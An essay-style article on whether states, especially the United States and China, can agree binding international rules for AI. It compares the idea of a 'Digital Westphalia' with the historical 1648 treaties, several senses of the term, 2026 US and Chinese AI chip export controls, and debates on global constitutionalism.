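# Digital Westphalia: whether states can agree shared rules for AI, and the argument that great powers will not limit their own capabilities

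## The claim, and the peace treaties it is named after

A "Digital Westphalia" would be a settlement among states on shared rules for artificial intelligence and digital technology. It is named after the Peace of Westphalia, the treaties of Münster and Osnabrück that ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648. Many textbooks treat that peace as the birth of the modern system of states. No such settlement exists for AI. Whether one is possible depends mostly on the great powers, the states strong enough to shape the international order by themselves. For AI, these are chiefly the United States and China. Lawyers and international relations scholars disagree about what these states would accept. Their disagreement predates AI and concerns whether law can restrain a state when it thinks its survival is at stake.

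Giorgia Cremona's *The Governance of Silicon* (2026), a short commentary for the Italian association Mondo Internazionale, argues that there will be no Digital Westphalia because "there is no shared interest in limiting ...". It compares three approaches to AI law. On her account, the United States leaves the field to private firms and steps in only when national security or the established order is at stake. China writes rules that protect the state from social upheaval. The European Union, which has neither a common defence nor technology companies of global rank, legislates and hopes that others will follow. European governments therefore expect the world's laws to converge gradually into a kind of constitution for the digital sphere, which Cremona calls an illusion. She argues that the predictive and military performance of AI models is a matter of survival for the powers that count,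 and that law without material force behind it is empty rhetoric.

Cremona never defines "cognitive weapons". Her next sentence is about prediction and military efficiency, which suggests she means AI systems for intelligence work and war. Elsewhere she writes of power over the psychology of whole populations, which would also include propaganda. This breadth matters because a state might refuse any limit on targeting software but still accept one on forged videos. She also cites no failed treaty and examines no negotiation, so the essay states a conviction more than it argues for one. But the conviction is widespread, and it has been defended at length by realists, theorists who hold that states without a common authority put their own security first.

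Her passage contains two claims: that states will not agree on shared rules for AI, and that no great power will limit its own capabilities. Cremona gives the second as the reason for the first, but the first does not follow from it. States can agree on how firms must test a medical product or label a synthetic video without limiting what they build for their armies. Two rivals could also cap one type of weapon by treaty and agree on nothing else. So evidence that great powers refuse to limit themselves is a strong reason to doubt a treaty on military AI, but a weak reason to doubt common product rules. Cremona's main example, the EU's AI Act, belongs with the product rules. The provisions she lists cover social scoring, the scraping of facial images and checks on high-risk systems, and none restricts weapons.

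### Kinds of rule and kinds of limit

How much either claim rules out depends on the kind of rule. A treaty is an agreement that binds states under international law. Governments negotiate and sign it, then usually must ratify it before it binds them. At Münster in 1648, the envoys promised to exchange ratifications within eight weeks. A government that breaks a treaty legally wrongs the other parties, who may demand redress or, if the breach is serious, stop complying themselves. A political declaration may use the same words and be adopted with the same ceremony, but it isn't legally binding, so a government that ignores it risks only its reputation.

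Domestic law usually has the best enforcement, through courts, regulators and fines, but it binds the state least, since a legislature can repeal its own law without other countries' consent. EU law is a hybrid. The member states created common institutions by treaty, and those institutions can now threaten a firm with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover under the AI Act. The Act does not bind governments outside the Union.

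Even a treaty can bind states only loosely. Ruohonen (2021), in *The Treachery of Images in the Digital Sovereignty Debate*, quotes the realist Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1949 that international rules in principle bind only the states that consent to them, and that many are so vague and so hedged with reservations that each state keeps great freedom when the time comes to comply.

Rules also differ in what they restrict. A capability limit restricts what a state may build or possess, such as a ceiling on the computing power used to train a model. A use limit restricts what a state may do with what it has, such as a requirement that a human approve every strike. Use limits are easier to accept because the state keeps the weapon and can quickly reverse its decision, but this also makes them less reassuring to a rival. A state that has dismantled a capability needs time to rebuild it, and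 is exposed during that time if the other side has cheated. Cremona's remark about limiting one's own weapons is most plausible for capability limits, and a great power that accepted only use limits would not clearly refute her.

In *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, the political scientist Stephen Krasner (2001) distinguishes four ways a ruler's freedom at home can be narrowed. In a convention, a ruler accepts outside scrutiny of domestic practices and keeps the promise whatever other rulers do; his example is human rights accords. In a contract, each party keeps its side only as long as the others keep theirs. In the other two, a stronger state leaves a weaker one worse off, either by threatening it (coercion) or by giving it no choice (imposition). An arms limit between rivals is naturally a contract, so each party needs some way to learn what the other is doing, whereas a common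 standard for consumer products can work without such monitoring.

### What the treaties of 1648 did

The Holy Roman Empire had existed since 962 and covered most of Central Europe. Its emperor, in this period always an Austrian Habsburg, presided over hundreds of "estates", the princes, bishops and free cities that ruled their own territories and sat in a common assembly, the Imperial Diet. The Library of Congress's *The Peace of Westphalia* (2017) names this decentralisation as one of the main causes of the war. In *Concrete Peace and General Order*, the legal historian Heinhard Steiger describes two wars in one: fighting began inside the Empire between the emperor and some of the estates, and foreign kings then joined in, Denmark's in 1625, Sweden's in 1630 and France's in 1635.

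The peace had to end both wars, and it took five years to negotiate. Emperor Ferdinand III and the Empire negotiated one treaty with Queen Christina of Sweden at Osnabrück and another with Louis XIV of France at Münster, where a Venetian ambassador, Alvise Contarini, mediated. Envoys signed both on 24 October 1648. According to exhibition documentation published by the regional association LWL, the congress aimed at a "universal peace" that would end four separate wars. It did not achieve this because France and Spain did not settle, and the treaty of Münster only obliged the emperor and the estates to stay out of their continuing war.

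According to the Osnabrück treaty (translated in the source collection German History in Documents and Images), the war had begun mainly over religion. The negotiators assigned church lands and revenues to whichever confession had held them on 1 January 1624, without trying to settle who was right. This arrangement would last until Catholics and Protestants agreed on doctrine. If they never agreed, it would stand as perpetual law.

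The same year, 1624, also determined rights of worship. Lutherans under a Catholic prince could continue to practise their religion if they had done so at any time that year. Subjects whose faith had no such history in the territory still received liberty of conscience, which allowed them to pray at home, attend services of their own confession nearby and send their children to schools abroad. Their ruler could not bar them from guilds, inheritances, hospitals or graveyards because of their religion. The treaty extended these rights to the Reformed (Calvinist) confession, but the Empire was to tolerate no others. Steiger notes that princes kept their old right to determine the religion of their lands, but only within the bounds of the 1624 rule. The rule thus restricted rulers in a matter they had regarded as their own.

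Catholics could have outvoted Protestants in the Diet, so the negotiators ruled out majority votes on religious questions and in effect gave each confession a veto. Whenever the Catholic and Protestant estates divided into two parties, over religion or any other matter on which they could not act as one body, only an amicable agreement between them could settle it.

The clause that later readers found most modern gave every estate the right to make alliances, with other estates or with foreign powers, for its preservation and security. But no alliance could be directed against the emperor, the Empire, the public peace or the treaty itself, or override the estate's oath to emperor and Empire. In today's terms this was a use limit, because it restricted the purposes of alliances without banning them.

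The treaty of Münster also contained capability limits, most of them local. The old English translation reproduced in the Fletcher School's *Treaty of Westphalia* gives France the right to garrison the fortress of Philippsburg on the Rhine, but only with so few soldiers that the neighbours would have no just cause for suspicion. The clause sets no number and appoints no inspector. The parties also agreed to raze the fortifications of five places on or near the upper Rhine, to keep soldiers out of them, and to build no forts along one bank of the river between Basel and Philippsburg. The treaty was far more lenient on armies in general. Everyone was to disband the troops then at war in the Empire, but each party could keep as many men at home "as he shall judge necessary for his Security". This illustrates the realist argument well, because the parties accepted firm limits on particular forts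 but left each other free to decide the size of their own armies, which mattered most.

Enforcement rested on a mutual guarantee, and the treaty set out its steps:

- All parties had to defend every article of the peace against any violator, whatever the violator's religion.
- An injured party had first to warn the offender off hostilities and to seek a friendly settlement or a judgment in court.
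- If three years of this brought no result, all parties had to join the injured one and help it "with Counsel and Force".

As parties to the treaties, France and Sweden became guarantors of the Empire's internal order, while individual estates gave up the right to pursue their claims by force.

The negotiators also declared the peace a perpetual law of the Empire, binding on those absent as well as those present, and ruled out in advance any appeal to earlier decrees or agreements, including those with the popes. In 1654, Steiger writes, the Diet accepted the treaties as part of the Empire's basic law. The peace was thus both an international treaty and part of the domestic constitution, and the emperor and the Diet could no longer change that part of the constitution without an act of international law. This is a far stronger commitment than a treaty or a statute alone, because repealing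 the law would have breached the treaty, and the foreign parties had a standing right to object.

The emperor protected his own lands better than those of others. Subjects from his hereditary lands who had fought for the other side received an amnesty and could return, but only if they obeyed the laws in force there. They did not recover property he had confiscated before they went over to Sweden or France.

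### The Westphalian myth

The textbook reading is simpler, and owes much to the legal scholar Leo Gross, who wrote for the peace's three-hundredth anniversary, soon after the founding of the United Nations. Gross (1948), in *The Peace of Westphalia, 1648–1948*, compared the peace to the UN Charter and reported the traditional view that it was a first attempt at something like world unity, built on states with "untrammeled sovereignty over certain territories and subordinated to no earthly authority". Shine (2016), in *Treaties and Turning Points*, recounts that Gross also called the peace "the majestic portal which leads from the old into the new world", and that scholars of law and politics largely adopted the image. On this reading, the treaties broke the authority of pope and emperor and left a Europe of equal states that were supreme within their own territory and had no right to interfere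 in one another's affairs.

Historians have since rejected most of this account. Osiander (2001), in *Sovereignty, International Relations, and the Westphalian Myth*, complained that international relations scholars argue about whether the "Westphalian system" is ending without noticing that their account of its origin is a myth. The plainest evidence is the wording of the treaties. *The non-Westphalian peace* (2014), an essay from Oxford University Press's collection of historical treaties, points out that neither the treaties nor the surrounding diplomatic papers mention state sovereignty as a principle of international order, and that the treaties don't mention the balance of power either. The clauses that later scholars read as grants of sovereignty belong to the settlement between the emperor and his estates, and they mostly confirm old rights within a feudal hierarchy that survived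 the treaties.

The alliance clause let German princes make alliances, but Shine observes that they had been doing so for at least half a century before the peace. Brandenburg, for example, allied itself with the Netherlands in 1605. After 1648 the princes had more freedom than a province but less than a state, because they still recognised the emperor as their overlord and sent envoys to a Diet that controlled legislation, war and taxation.

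The principle of non-interference, that rulers should keep out of one another's domestic affairs, came later still. Krasner traces it to two eighteenth-century jurists, Christian Wolff and Emmerich de Vattel. Latin American governments championed it in the nineteenth century because they were weak and had much to fear from strong states, and the United States formally accepted it only in the 1930s. Krasner adds that rulers have broken the principle throughout its history. In his view, every major peace treaty since 1648, including Westphalia, has violated the model of the autonomous state in some way. Schmidt (2011), in *To Order the Minds of Scholars*, found that phrases such as "Westphalian system" took on their present meaning of sovereignty, territory and non-intervention only from the late 1960s. Before that, writers had also used the peace to stand for a community of states and for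 the beginnings of collective security.

The guarantee is the strongest evidence against the textbook reading. The historian Patrick Milton argues that the peace made intervention in the Empire more likely because it gave outside powers a legal basis for it. Close (2024), in a review of Milton's *Intervention and State Sovereignty in Central Europe, 1500–1780*, finds this persuasive and quotes Milton's conclusion that the peace helped to establish "internationally guaranteed minority rights, enforceable through intervention". This is nearly the opposite of what "Westphalian" means in international relations. The guarantee also gave France and Sweden what Close calls a ready-made excuse to intervene.

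Steiger rejects the myth but still thinks 1648 was important. He agrees that the treaties created no general legal order for Europe, but he considers it new that powers made peace by treaty as equals, across a religious divide and with no one ranked above them. In his view, the treaties confirmed a change that had been under way since the fourteenth century. The Oxford University Press essay places the new order later and finds its clearest expression in the Peace of Utrecht of 1713. The two accounts conflict over the international clauses. Steiger regards the guarantee and the priority over earlier law as new, while the essay finds nothing in the clauses that older peace treaties lacked. But the accounts agree on the point that matters for the borrowed name, which is that the treaties bound rulers in their treatment of religion without founding a system of sovereign equals.

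### The capacity to govern

Jukka Ruohonen, a Finnish researcher who writes on European claims to "digital sovereignty", draws a different lesson from the same history, that state capacity mattered more than territory. He is answering the usual objection to applying Westphalia to the internet, which is that sovereignty needs territory and data move across borders. Before 1648, he argues, the German princes had territory, but their administrations were weak and they held no monopoly of force. They could not tax steadily enough to pay professional armies, so they hired mercenaries with borrowed money, and the mercenaries looted when the money ran out. The peace encouraged change, and over about a hundred years rulers disbanded the independent militias, put finance under a common bureaucracy and centralised military command.

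The causal claim is weaker than the description. A century is a long time for one treaty to keep having effects, and the Oxford University Press essay places the peace within a wave of civil wars between 1640 and 1668 that strengthened central governments in several major powers regardless of the treaty. Ruohonen's practical point still holds. A rule has little effect unless some administration can carry it out and override everyone else's decisions within the territory. He mentions European authorities' early trouble enforcing the EU's data protection law, and he likens today's large technology companies to the East India Company, a private firm that waged its own wars.

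This comes close to Cremona's complaint that Europe writes laws it cannot back. But Cremona thinks the missing element is the industrial and military strength to compel others, while for Ruohonen it is administration, legitimacy and the rule of law, which a middling state can build without becoming a great power. For AI, Ruohonen's point applies even to great powers, because private companies develop many of the most capable models, and a government that signed a limit on those models would first have to be able to impose it at home.

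### Which Westphalia the analogy borrows

"Digital Westphalia" can refer to the textbook Westphalia or the historical one, and the two lead to opposite proposals. Applied to AI, the textbook version is an agreement between states not to interfere with one another. Each government would regulate its own companies, arm itself as it saw fit and stay out of other countries' networks. Washington and Beijing could accept the first two terms without giving up any system, so Cremona's objection does not apply to those terms. The historical version is a set of binding limits on what rulers may do at home, which foreign powers are entitled to enforce. The settlement Cremona declares impossible is much closer to the historical version.

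The history supports her opponents by showing that law can limit rulers even on matters they consider existential. Rulers had fought for decades over religion, which mattered greatly to them, and then accepted enforceable limits on it. The Habsburg emperor, himself a great power, let two foreign crowns guarantee the constitution of his own Empire.

But the parties signed only after the war had killed an estimated five to eight million people. Supporters of a Digital Westphalia want rules before a catastrophe, and the original is no precedent for that. The burdens also fell unevenly. France gained Metz, Toul, Verdun and the Habsburg rights in Alsace. Sweden gained half of Pomerania, other lands on the Baltic and North Sea coasts, and five million thalers for withdrawing its armies. The limits France accepted in return were minor. It agreed to a small garrison at Philippsburg, the demolition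 of some forts, and the preservation of the Catholic religion in Alsace, which was easy for a Catholic king. The powers that had done best in the war wrote the heavier limits for others, and this part of the settlement fits Cremona's view that rules come from those with the force to impose them.

The guarantee is even harder to copy. It was credible because the emperor had reason to fear the French and Swedish armies. No third party can threaten both the United States and China in a comparable way, so a limit on their AI would have to depend on what each could do to the other.

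The 1624 rule also has no obvious counterpart for AI. A claimant could hope to prove who had held a monastery on a certain day in 1624, and the monastery would still be there after ratification. A treaty that froze AI capabilities at their level on an agreed date would need a way to measure that level inside a rival's data centres, and newer models would be running there by the time the parties ratified it.

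## What people mean by a "Digital Westphalia"

Cremona denies that a Digital Westphalia will come. Other writers think one is already taking shape, but most of them don't contradict her because they mean something else by the phrase. It has at least four senses: digital borders, separate systems, states over firms, and mutual restraint. Only mutual restraint requires a great power to accept a limit on its own AI.

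### Digital borders

The American security scholars Demchak and Dombrowski predicted in *Rise of a Cybered Westphalian Age* (2011) that states would divide up the internet much as settlers had fenced the American prairie. They use "border" to mean a state's control, backed by military force, over which data enter and leave its territory.

Demchak and Dombrowski thought a computer worm called Stuxnet had started the process. Stuxnet spread through infected USB sticks and printer software for about a year before it became known in 2010. It did no harm until it found the control system of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, and then it made the centrifuges unstable. Governments had already suffered a great deal of digital theft and spying, but it was unclear whether such intrusions could do strategic damage. Stuxnet showed that an attacker could wreck machinery from far away, even if the machinery was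 disconnected from the internet. If code could do this to centrifuges, it could probably do it to dams and power stations. Demchak and Dombrowski concluded that governments would have to respond, and would do so as states usually do, by controlling what crosses their borders.

They argue that borders would make attacks more difficult and expensive. On an open network, an attacker can choose the target and the scale of the attack from a safe distance. If the target country filters incoming traffic, the attacker has to get around the filter, often by sending people instead of data. People are expensive and sometimes disloyal, and security services can notice them. An attacker who fails also needs longer to regroup, and attacking many countries at once takes far more coordination.

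Stuxnet is a poor example for this argument. People carried it in on physical devices, so a filter on Iran's cables might not have stopped it. Its makers, whom most analysts identify as the United States and Israel, also clearly had the resources for the extra work that borders would impose. Demchak and Dombrowski claim only that borders would hinder the great majority of attackers, who lack exceptional skills. Digital borders would therefore be least effective against the great powers.

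The paper argued that there were few technical obstacles to digital borders, since every cable and server has an owner whom a government can regulate. China already channelled its international traffic through gateways in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, and a Swedish law of 2008 allowed the state to monitor all traffic in and out of the country. The paper treated a military cyber command as the clearest sign of a border, because a state that creates one declares that it has digital territory to defend. Its model was the US Cyber Command, which began operating in 2010. The commander also headed the National Security Agency, the main US agency for electronic spying, so one person was in charge of attack, defence and intelligence.

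A full Digital Westphalia in this sense would require more than national controls. Demchak and Dombrowski expected formal agreement on borders "accepted by all states". Each state would then be responsible for attacks launched from its territory. If a state neither stopped an attack nor let the victim stop it, the victim could treat that state as the attack's sponsor.

States have built many of the controls but have not agreed on the law. Lahmann (2021), in *On the Politics and Ideologies of the Sovereignty Discourse in Cyberspace*, describes three camps. China, Russia and Iran hold that a government may control the internet within its own borders, a position he calls "cyber-Westphalia". A growing number of other states accept the view of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential 2017 expert study, that a cyber operation can break international law by violating another state's sovereignty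 even if it involves no force or coercion. Britain's attorney general denied in 2018 that any such rule exists, and the Pentagon's chief lawyer took a similar but more cautious line in 2020. Lahmann calls this third position, held by the United States and its closest allies, "cyber imperialism". He connects it with the American doctrine of "defend forward", which means disrupting hostile activity at its source, often inside other countries' networks. The United States, whose cyber command was supposed to mark the new borders, was thus reluctant to treat other countries' borders as binding.

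### Separate systems that still work together

Warwick Powell, an adjunct professor at Queensland University of Technology, uses the term in a more technical sense in *The Coming Digital Westphalia* (2024). His example is a folding phone from the Chinese company Huawei that runs Huawei's own operating system, HarmonyOS. He argues that American firms have supplied most of the world's digital systems for thirty years, and that Washington has used this position as a weapon. His main evidence is SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages. The US Treasury obtained access to SWIFT's data after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and American officials later pressed SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks. He says other countries now want systems that no foreign government can switch off.

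Powell gives his Digital Westphalia five features:

- **Digital sovereignty:** each country sets its own rules for data and develops digital systems located and governed within its borders.
- **Open source:** these systems rest on software that anyone may inspect and adapt, which makes it easier for them to work together.
- **Collective truths:** each society keeps a common stock of accepted facts and does not split into hostile "truth tribes".
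- **Distributed ledgers:** many parties hold copies of the same records, so that none of them can alter the records alone.
- **Data ecologies:** countries run data systems as public goods and put the public interest above private profit.

A Digital Westphalia in this sense exists when countries can run their own hardware, software and standards, and those systems still exchange data across borders. Powell's evidence is much better for independence than for interoperability. He counts China among a handful of countries that are already digitally sovereign. A smaller country that buys Chinese systems may only be replacing one supplier with another. The political economist Stephen Weymouth argues in *Digital Disintegration* (2025) that Chinese cloud and surveillance exports deepen the buyers' dependence, and he cites a count of 97 Chinese cloud zones in 37 partner countries. Open-source software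 reduces this dependence because buyers can modify it, but chips and data centres are much harder to copy.

Powell offers distributed ledgers as a substitute for trust. A ledger can show that nobody has altered a record since it was made, but not that the record was true or complete to begin with. That may be enough for payments, but two rivals who each wanted to know how many AI chips the other was running would still need an independent way to check the entries.

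### States over firms

Powell also uses the phrase for a political proposal. In an undated essay for Asia Law Portal, he calls for a "new peace" that would put the nation-state back at the centre of digital affairs. He opposes "techno-feudalism", a system in which a few large firms own the storage, computing power and algorithms that everyone else needs, and collect rent on them as landlords once did on land. Governments worry about foreign technology because they want control over what happens at home, and Powell argues that in many countries the large platforms threaten that control more than a foreign state does.

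He wants governments to regulate data flows together, through frameworks that leave each in charge of its own data. He cites the EU's data protection law and China's *Positions on Global Digital Governance*, and thinks the two are compatible. He also wants open-source systems and shared truths, though he says governments need not decide what is true themselves. He says societies need authorities that people recognise, but leaves open how an authority would earn that recognition.

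In this sense, a Digital Westphalia exists if states in general, including middling ones, can impose their own data laws on global firms and have agreed on how data may cross borders. That would be a real settlement among states, which separate systems need not be. But it would restrain companies without limiting governments. Powell himself reports that US agencies compel technology firms to hand over personal data and buy more from commercial brokers. Giving states authority over firms would not stop this, and might make it easier.

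### Mutual restraint

Cremona uses "Digital Westphalia" to mean a settlement in which states restrain themselves. She does not say what would count as one, but her objection implies that the great powers would have to accept a common rule that binds them under international law and forbids something they could otherwise do.

A treaty that limits either capabilities or uses could pass this test. A political declaration would fail because it isn't binding. Common safety standards for consumer products would also fail, unless they covered what governments do. An agreement between the United States and China to keep powerful models away from everyone else would fail too, though it might later lead to limits on their own systems.

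### Neighbouring terms

"Digital sovereignty" describes the position of a single actor, whereas every sense of Digital Westphalia concerns relations between states, or between states and firms. A state can seek digital sovereignty alone and against everyone else's wishes. Some accounts also apply the term to actors other than states. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, examine what governments and corporations gain from AI in the domains of violence, markets and rights, and Ruohonen extends the idea to individuals' sovereignty over their digital lives.

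The "splinternet" is an internet that has broken into parts with little or no connection between them. Digital borders and separate systems can exist without such a break. Demchak and Dombrowski imagined filters so fast that most users would never notice them. Powell makes interoperability part of his definition of a Digital Westphalia, so a splinternet would be a failed version of it.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed a Digital Geneva Convention in February 2017. He wanted governments to promise not to attack civilian infrastructure or technology companies in peacetime, to report software flaws to the makers instead of stockpiling them, and to show restraint in developing cyber weapons. Of these related ideas, it comes closest to mutual restraint, because states would be limiting themselves. But it covered cyberattacks, and most of its terms were limits on use. It would also have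 protected Microsoft itself.

Weymouth's "techno-blocs" are coalitions of governments and firms that pool control over what AI needs, such as chips, data centres, energy and capital, and shut others out. For example, in 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to adopt US security standards, and offered money and cheap energy, in return for access to advanced Nvidia chips. The blocs can overlap, and within them a few states and firms control the most advanced AI while the rest accept a subordinate place. Unlike a techno-bloc, whose members bargain for their terms, any Westphalian settlement would have rules that applied to states generally.

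### Two test cases

On 19 November 2026 the United States put into force a rule on remote access to AI chips. The rule is meant to stop companies from getting round limits on chip exports by renting the same chips in a third country, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports.

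The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the rule. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world, needs a US licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 Nvidia H200 chips, based on their published specifications. Linked data centres count as one. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia,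 Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for many transactions with US-headquartered companies.

This is a poor fit for digital borders, because the rule depends more on a company's nationality than on where the computing happens. A Malaysian firm that rents out American chips in Kuala Lumpur may need US permission to serve a large Chinese customer, even though no chip leaves Malaysia. The headquarters test is older than the rule. According to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the bureau confirmed in May that a 2023 licence requirement covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they operate. Regulating by allegiance more than by territory is closer to the feudal order that textbooks say Westphalia ended.

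The rule's effect on separate systems is mixed. It gives Chinese companies another reason to build their own chips, but it also cuts a connection that Powell's scheme would keep open. The rule clearly gives Washington power over firms such as Nvidia and the cloud companies. But it also gives Washington influence over what Malaysian companies do, which Malaysia's government may not regard as a return of the nation-state. The rule involves no mutual restraint, because it limits a rival's computing power but not what the US government may build or use. No other state agreed to it, so Washington can change it alone. In January 2026 Washington had loosened its policy on direct sales, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of the H200 and comparable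 chips to China.

China's commerce ministry published its own draft export controls on 16 October 2026. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

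The Chinese draft looks much more like a border than the American rule does. It regulates technology when it leaves the country and lets foreigners use what stays inside, whereas the American rule regulates use in third countries. The draft also weakens Powell's argument that other countries can escape American control by adopting and adapting Chinese technology. They can still adopt and adapt open models already released, but they would need a licence from Beijing for the newest restricted models.

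The ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse, but the draft doesn't restrain the Chinese government itself. It restricts what Chinese companies may send abroad, and the government keeps whatever they build. The two governments now both license exports of AI technology without having promised each other anything. Existing trade law doesn't supply shared rules either. Weymouth notes that chip controls fall largely outside World Trade Organization rules or under their national security exceptions.

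### Who the parties would be

All four senses assume that states make the decisions. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs a political risk consultancy, doubts this. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, he argues that the power of a few very large technology companies could end the Westphalian system. He later applied the idea to AI with Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection. In *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) describe a "technopolar" order, in which technology companies hold the kind of power in their own domains that only states once held.

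Bremmer and Suleyman argue that outside China, a handful of companies decide what AI models can do, who may use them and on what terms, and that only those companies understand the models well. China is a partial exception because it has built its technology companies into the state. Governments move too slowly to catch up, so an agreement that left the companies out would commit governments to promises they could not keep. Bremmer and Suleyman conclude that AI companies should attend international summits and sign any agreements on AI, although states should keep a final veto.

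Suleyman had an obvious interest in a seat for AI companies, but that interest does not make his argument wrong. Weymouth agrees with much of it. He calls the leading firms "digital warlords" and notes that Nvidia supplied 92 per cent of the specialised processors in data centres. But he gives a different account of what followed, in which governments have responded with export controls, bans and partnerships, and the firms increasingly work with them. He still sees the firms as centres of power that no government fully controls, but says they need things that governments can grant or refuse, such as energy, land and access to markets.

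The chip rules of 2026 support this reply. Nvidia still needed a licence despite its market share, and the companies that rent out its chips must now ask who owns their customers. Governments acted faster than Bremmer and Suleyman feared, at least in controlling a physical product with few makers. Their thesis holds up better for trained models, which are easy to copy and need far fewer chips to run than to train.

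Even if firms hold much of the capability, that doesn't mean they should be parties to a treaty. Under international law, treaties bind states and international organisations. A company's signature would have roughly the force of a public promise, like the signatures of the ten companies that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. Governments can instead bind companies through domestic law. Weak governments may fail at this, but the United States and China have both shown that they can restrict what their AI companies export. The veto is a further problem, because if a company signed a limit on military models and its government then ordered it to build one, Bremmer and Suleyman's own rule suggests the government would win.

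A better reason to include the companies is that they know how large their training runs are and where their chips are, and any limit would require that information. They could supply it as witnesses or inspected parties without signing anything. The peace of 1648 shows that a settlement can also give rights and duties to bodies that are not fully sovereign, as it did to the German princes, but an emperor, a king and a queen backed that settlement.

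### Borders and separate systems without restraint

States could fully establish digital borders and separate technology systems without achieving mutual restraint. Suppose every state filtered its traffic, recognised other states' digital borders and took responsibility for hackers on its territory. Suppose also that China and the United States each ran their own chips, operating systems and models, but the two systems still exchanged messages and payments through common protocols. This would be the Westphalian age Demchak and Dombrowski describe, and most of the one Powell describes. Yet neither government would have given up the right to train a larger model or to let software choose targets.

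With separate systems, the United States and China might even arm faster. Demchak and Dombrowski expected arms races to continue in a world with digital borders, and their preferred sign of a border is a new military command. Separate systems require each side to build capabilities that it used to buy. They would also weaken Washington's leverage over China, since Washington can restrict China's computing only as long as Chinese companies want American chips. Losing that leverage might give Washington a reason to negotiate, but it would not by itself give either side a reason to accept a limit.

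Conversely, the two governments could agree to keep AI out of a particular military decision without changing how open or closed their networks are.

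## Global constitutionalism and its digital version

Cremona thinks European governments expect national laws to converge into "a sort of global constitutionalism for the digital sphere". She also says Europeans believe a well-drafted treaty can alter the balance of power, but she quotes no minister or official document to support either claim. Legal scholars have developed the thesis furthest, and most of them make more cautious claims.

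This expectation combines legal convergence with global constitutionalism, though neither requires the other. Legal convergence means that the laws of different countries become more alike. Global constitutionalism is the view that international law is acquiring, or should acquire, constitutional features that bind states to common principles. If every country copied the EU's data protection law, their laws would converge, but each parliament could still repeal its copy. Conversely, the members of a federation share a constitution but keep different laws on many subjects. For military AI, binding states to common rules matters more than making their laws alike, because a state could not rely on a law that its rival was free to repeal.

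### A constitution without a world state

Few of the lawyers who write about a global constitution want a world government. In *Compensatory Constitutionalism* (2006), the international lawyer Anne Peters starts from the fact that national constitutions protect rights and divide power less fully when decisions move to international bodies or private organisations that no single constitution governs. She argues that international law can and should make up for this loss.

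Peters accepts that no international constitution exists in a formal sense, but thinks some fundamental norms already function as one. A state therefore can't simply discard such a norm when it conflicts with the national constitution. The international norm doesn't automatically take precedence either, because these norms form a network without a fixed ranking, and somebody has to weigh the interests in each case. She also holds that state consent is no longer the only source of international law's legitimacy, which is the part of her view a realist would find hardest to accept.

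In *The United Nations Charter as Constitution of the International Community* (1998), Bardo Fassbender argues that fifty years of practice have turned the Charter, which began as a treaty in 1945, into the constitution of the whole international community, including those who never signed it. He draws conclusions from this about how lawyers should interpret and amend the Charter, and about how the UN admits and expels members. The text gives him some support, since Article 103 ranks duties under the Charter above duties under any other treaty. But even if the Charter is a constitution, amending it requires ratification by all five permanent members of the Security Council, so each of them can block any new restriction on itself.

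In *Does the Constitutionalization of International Law Still Have a Chance?*, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas (2006) argues that a constitution does not need a state to enforce it. Immanuel Kant thought that reason demanded a world republic but settled for a voluntary league, because states "do not at all want" to live under common coercive laws. Habermas thinks Kant chose the wrong goal because he conflated a state with a constitution. A state is a hierarchy of offices that can carry out decisions, while a constitution is a set of rights that free and equal members grant one another. The European nation-state combined the two, but they can exist separately.

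Habermas's best example is the European Union, whose members obey law made in Brussels and Luxembourg even though they control their own police and armies. He also compares international organisations with the early modern treaties between a prince and the estates, which limited the ruler by dividing power between the two. The Holy Roman Empire after 1648 fits this description well.

Habermas proposes a system with three levels. At the top, a reformed UN would have only two tasks, keeping the peace and protecting human rights, and enough power to perform them. In the middle, the major powers would deal with economic and ecological problems in permanent conferences, and smaller countries would join continental unions in order to take part. Nation-states would remain as the bottom level. He wrote before governments worried much about AI, but most AI rules would probably belong to the middle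 level, where the great powers bargain. Cremona expects agreement to fail at that level.

*Appeal of the Project of Global Constitutionalism to Public International Lawyers* distinguishes writers who describe the constitutionalism the world already has from those who describe the one it should have. Fassbender's thesis is mainly descriptive. Peters finds constitutional norms in existing law and also recommends more of them. Habermas mostly defends a goal, and he openly acknowledges the evidence that it is not near. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's authorization. In 1994 the commander of the UN troops in Rwanda warned of an imminent mass murder, and the UN hesitated while some 800,000 people were killed.

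Cremona disputes a prediction about what states will do, so she could be right that great powers will refuse common limits on AI even if Habermas is right that they ought to accept some. But confidence in the convergence thesis often rests on the merits of a global constitution, which are not evidence that one is coming.

### From governments to platforms

Digital constitutionalism applies constitutional ideas to technology. It aims to protect people against companies at least as much as against the state, whereas traditional constitutional law protects them mainly against the state.

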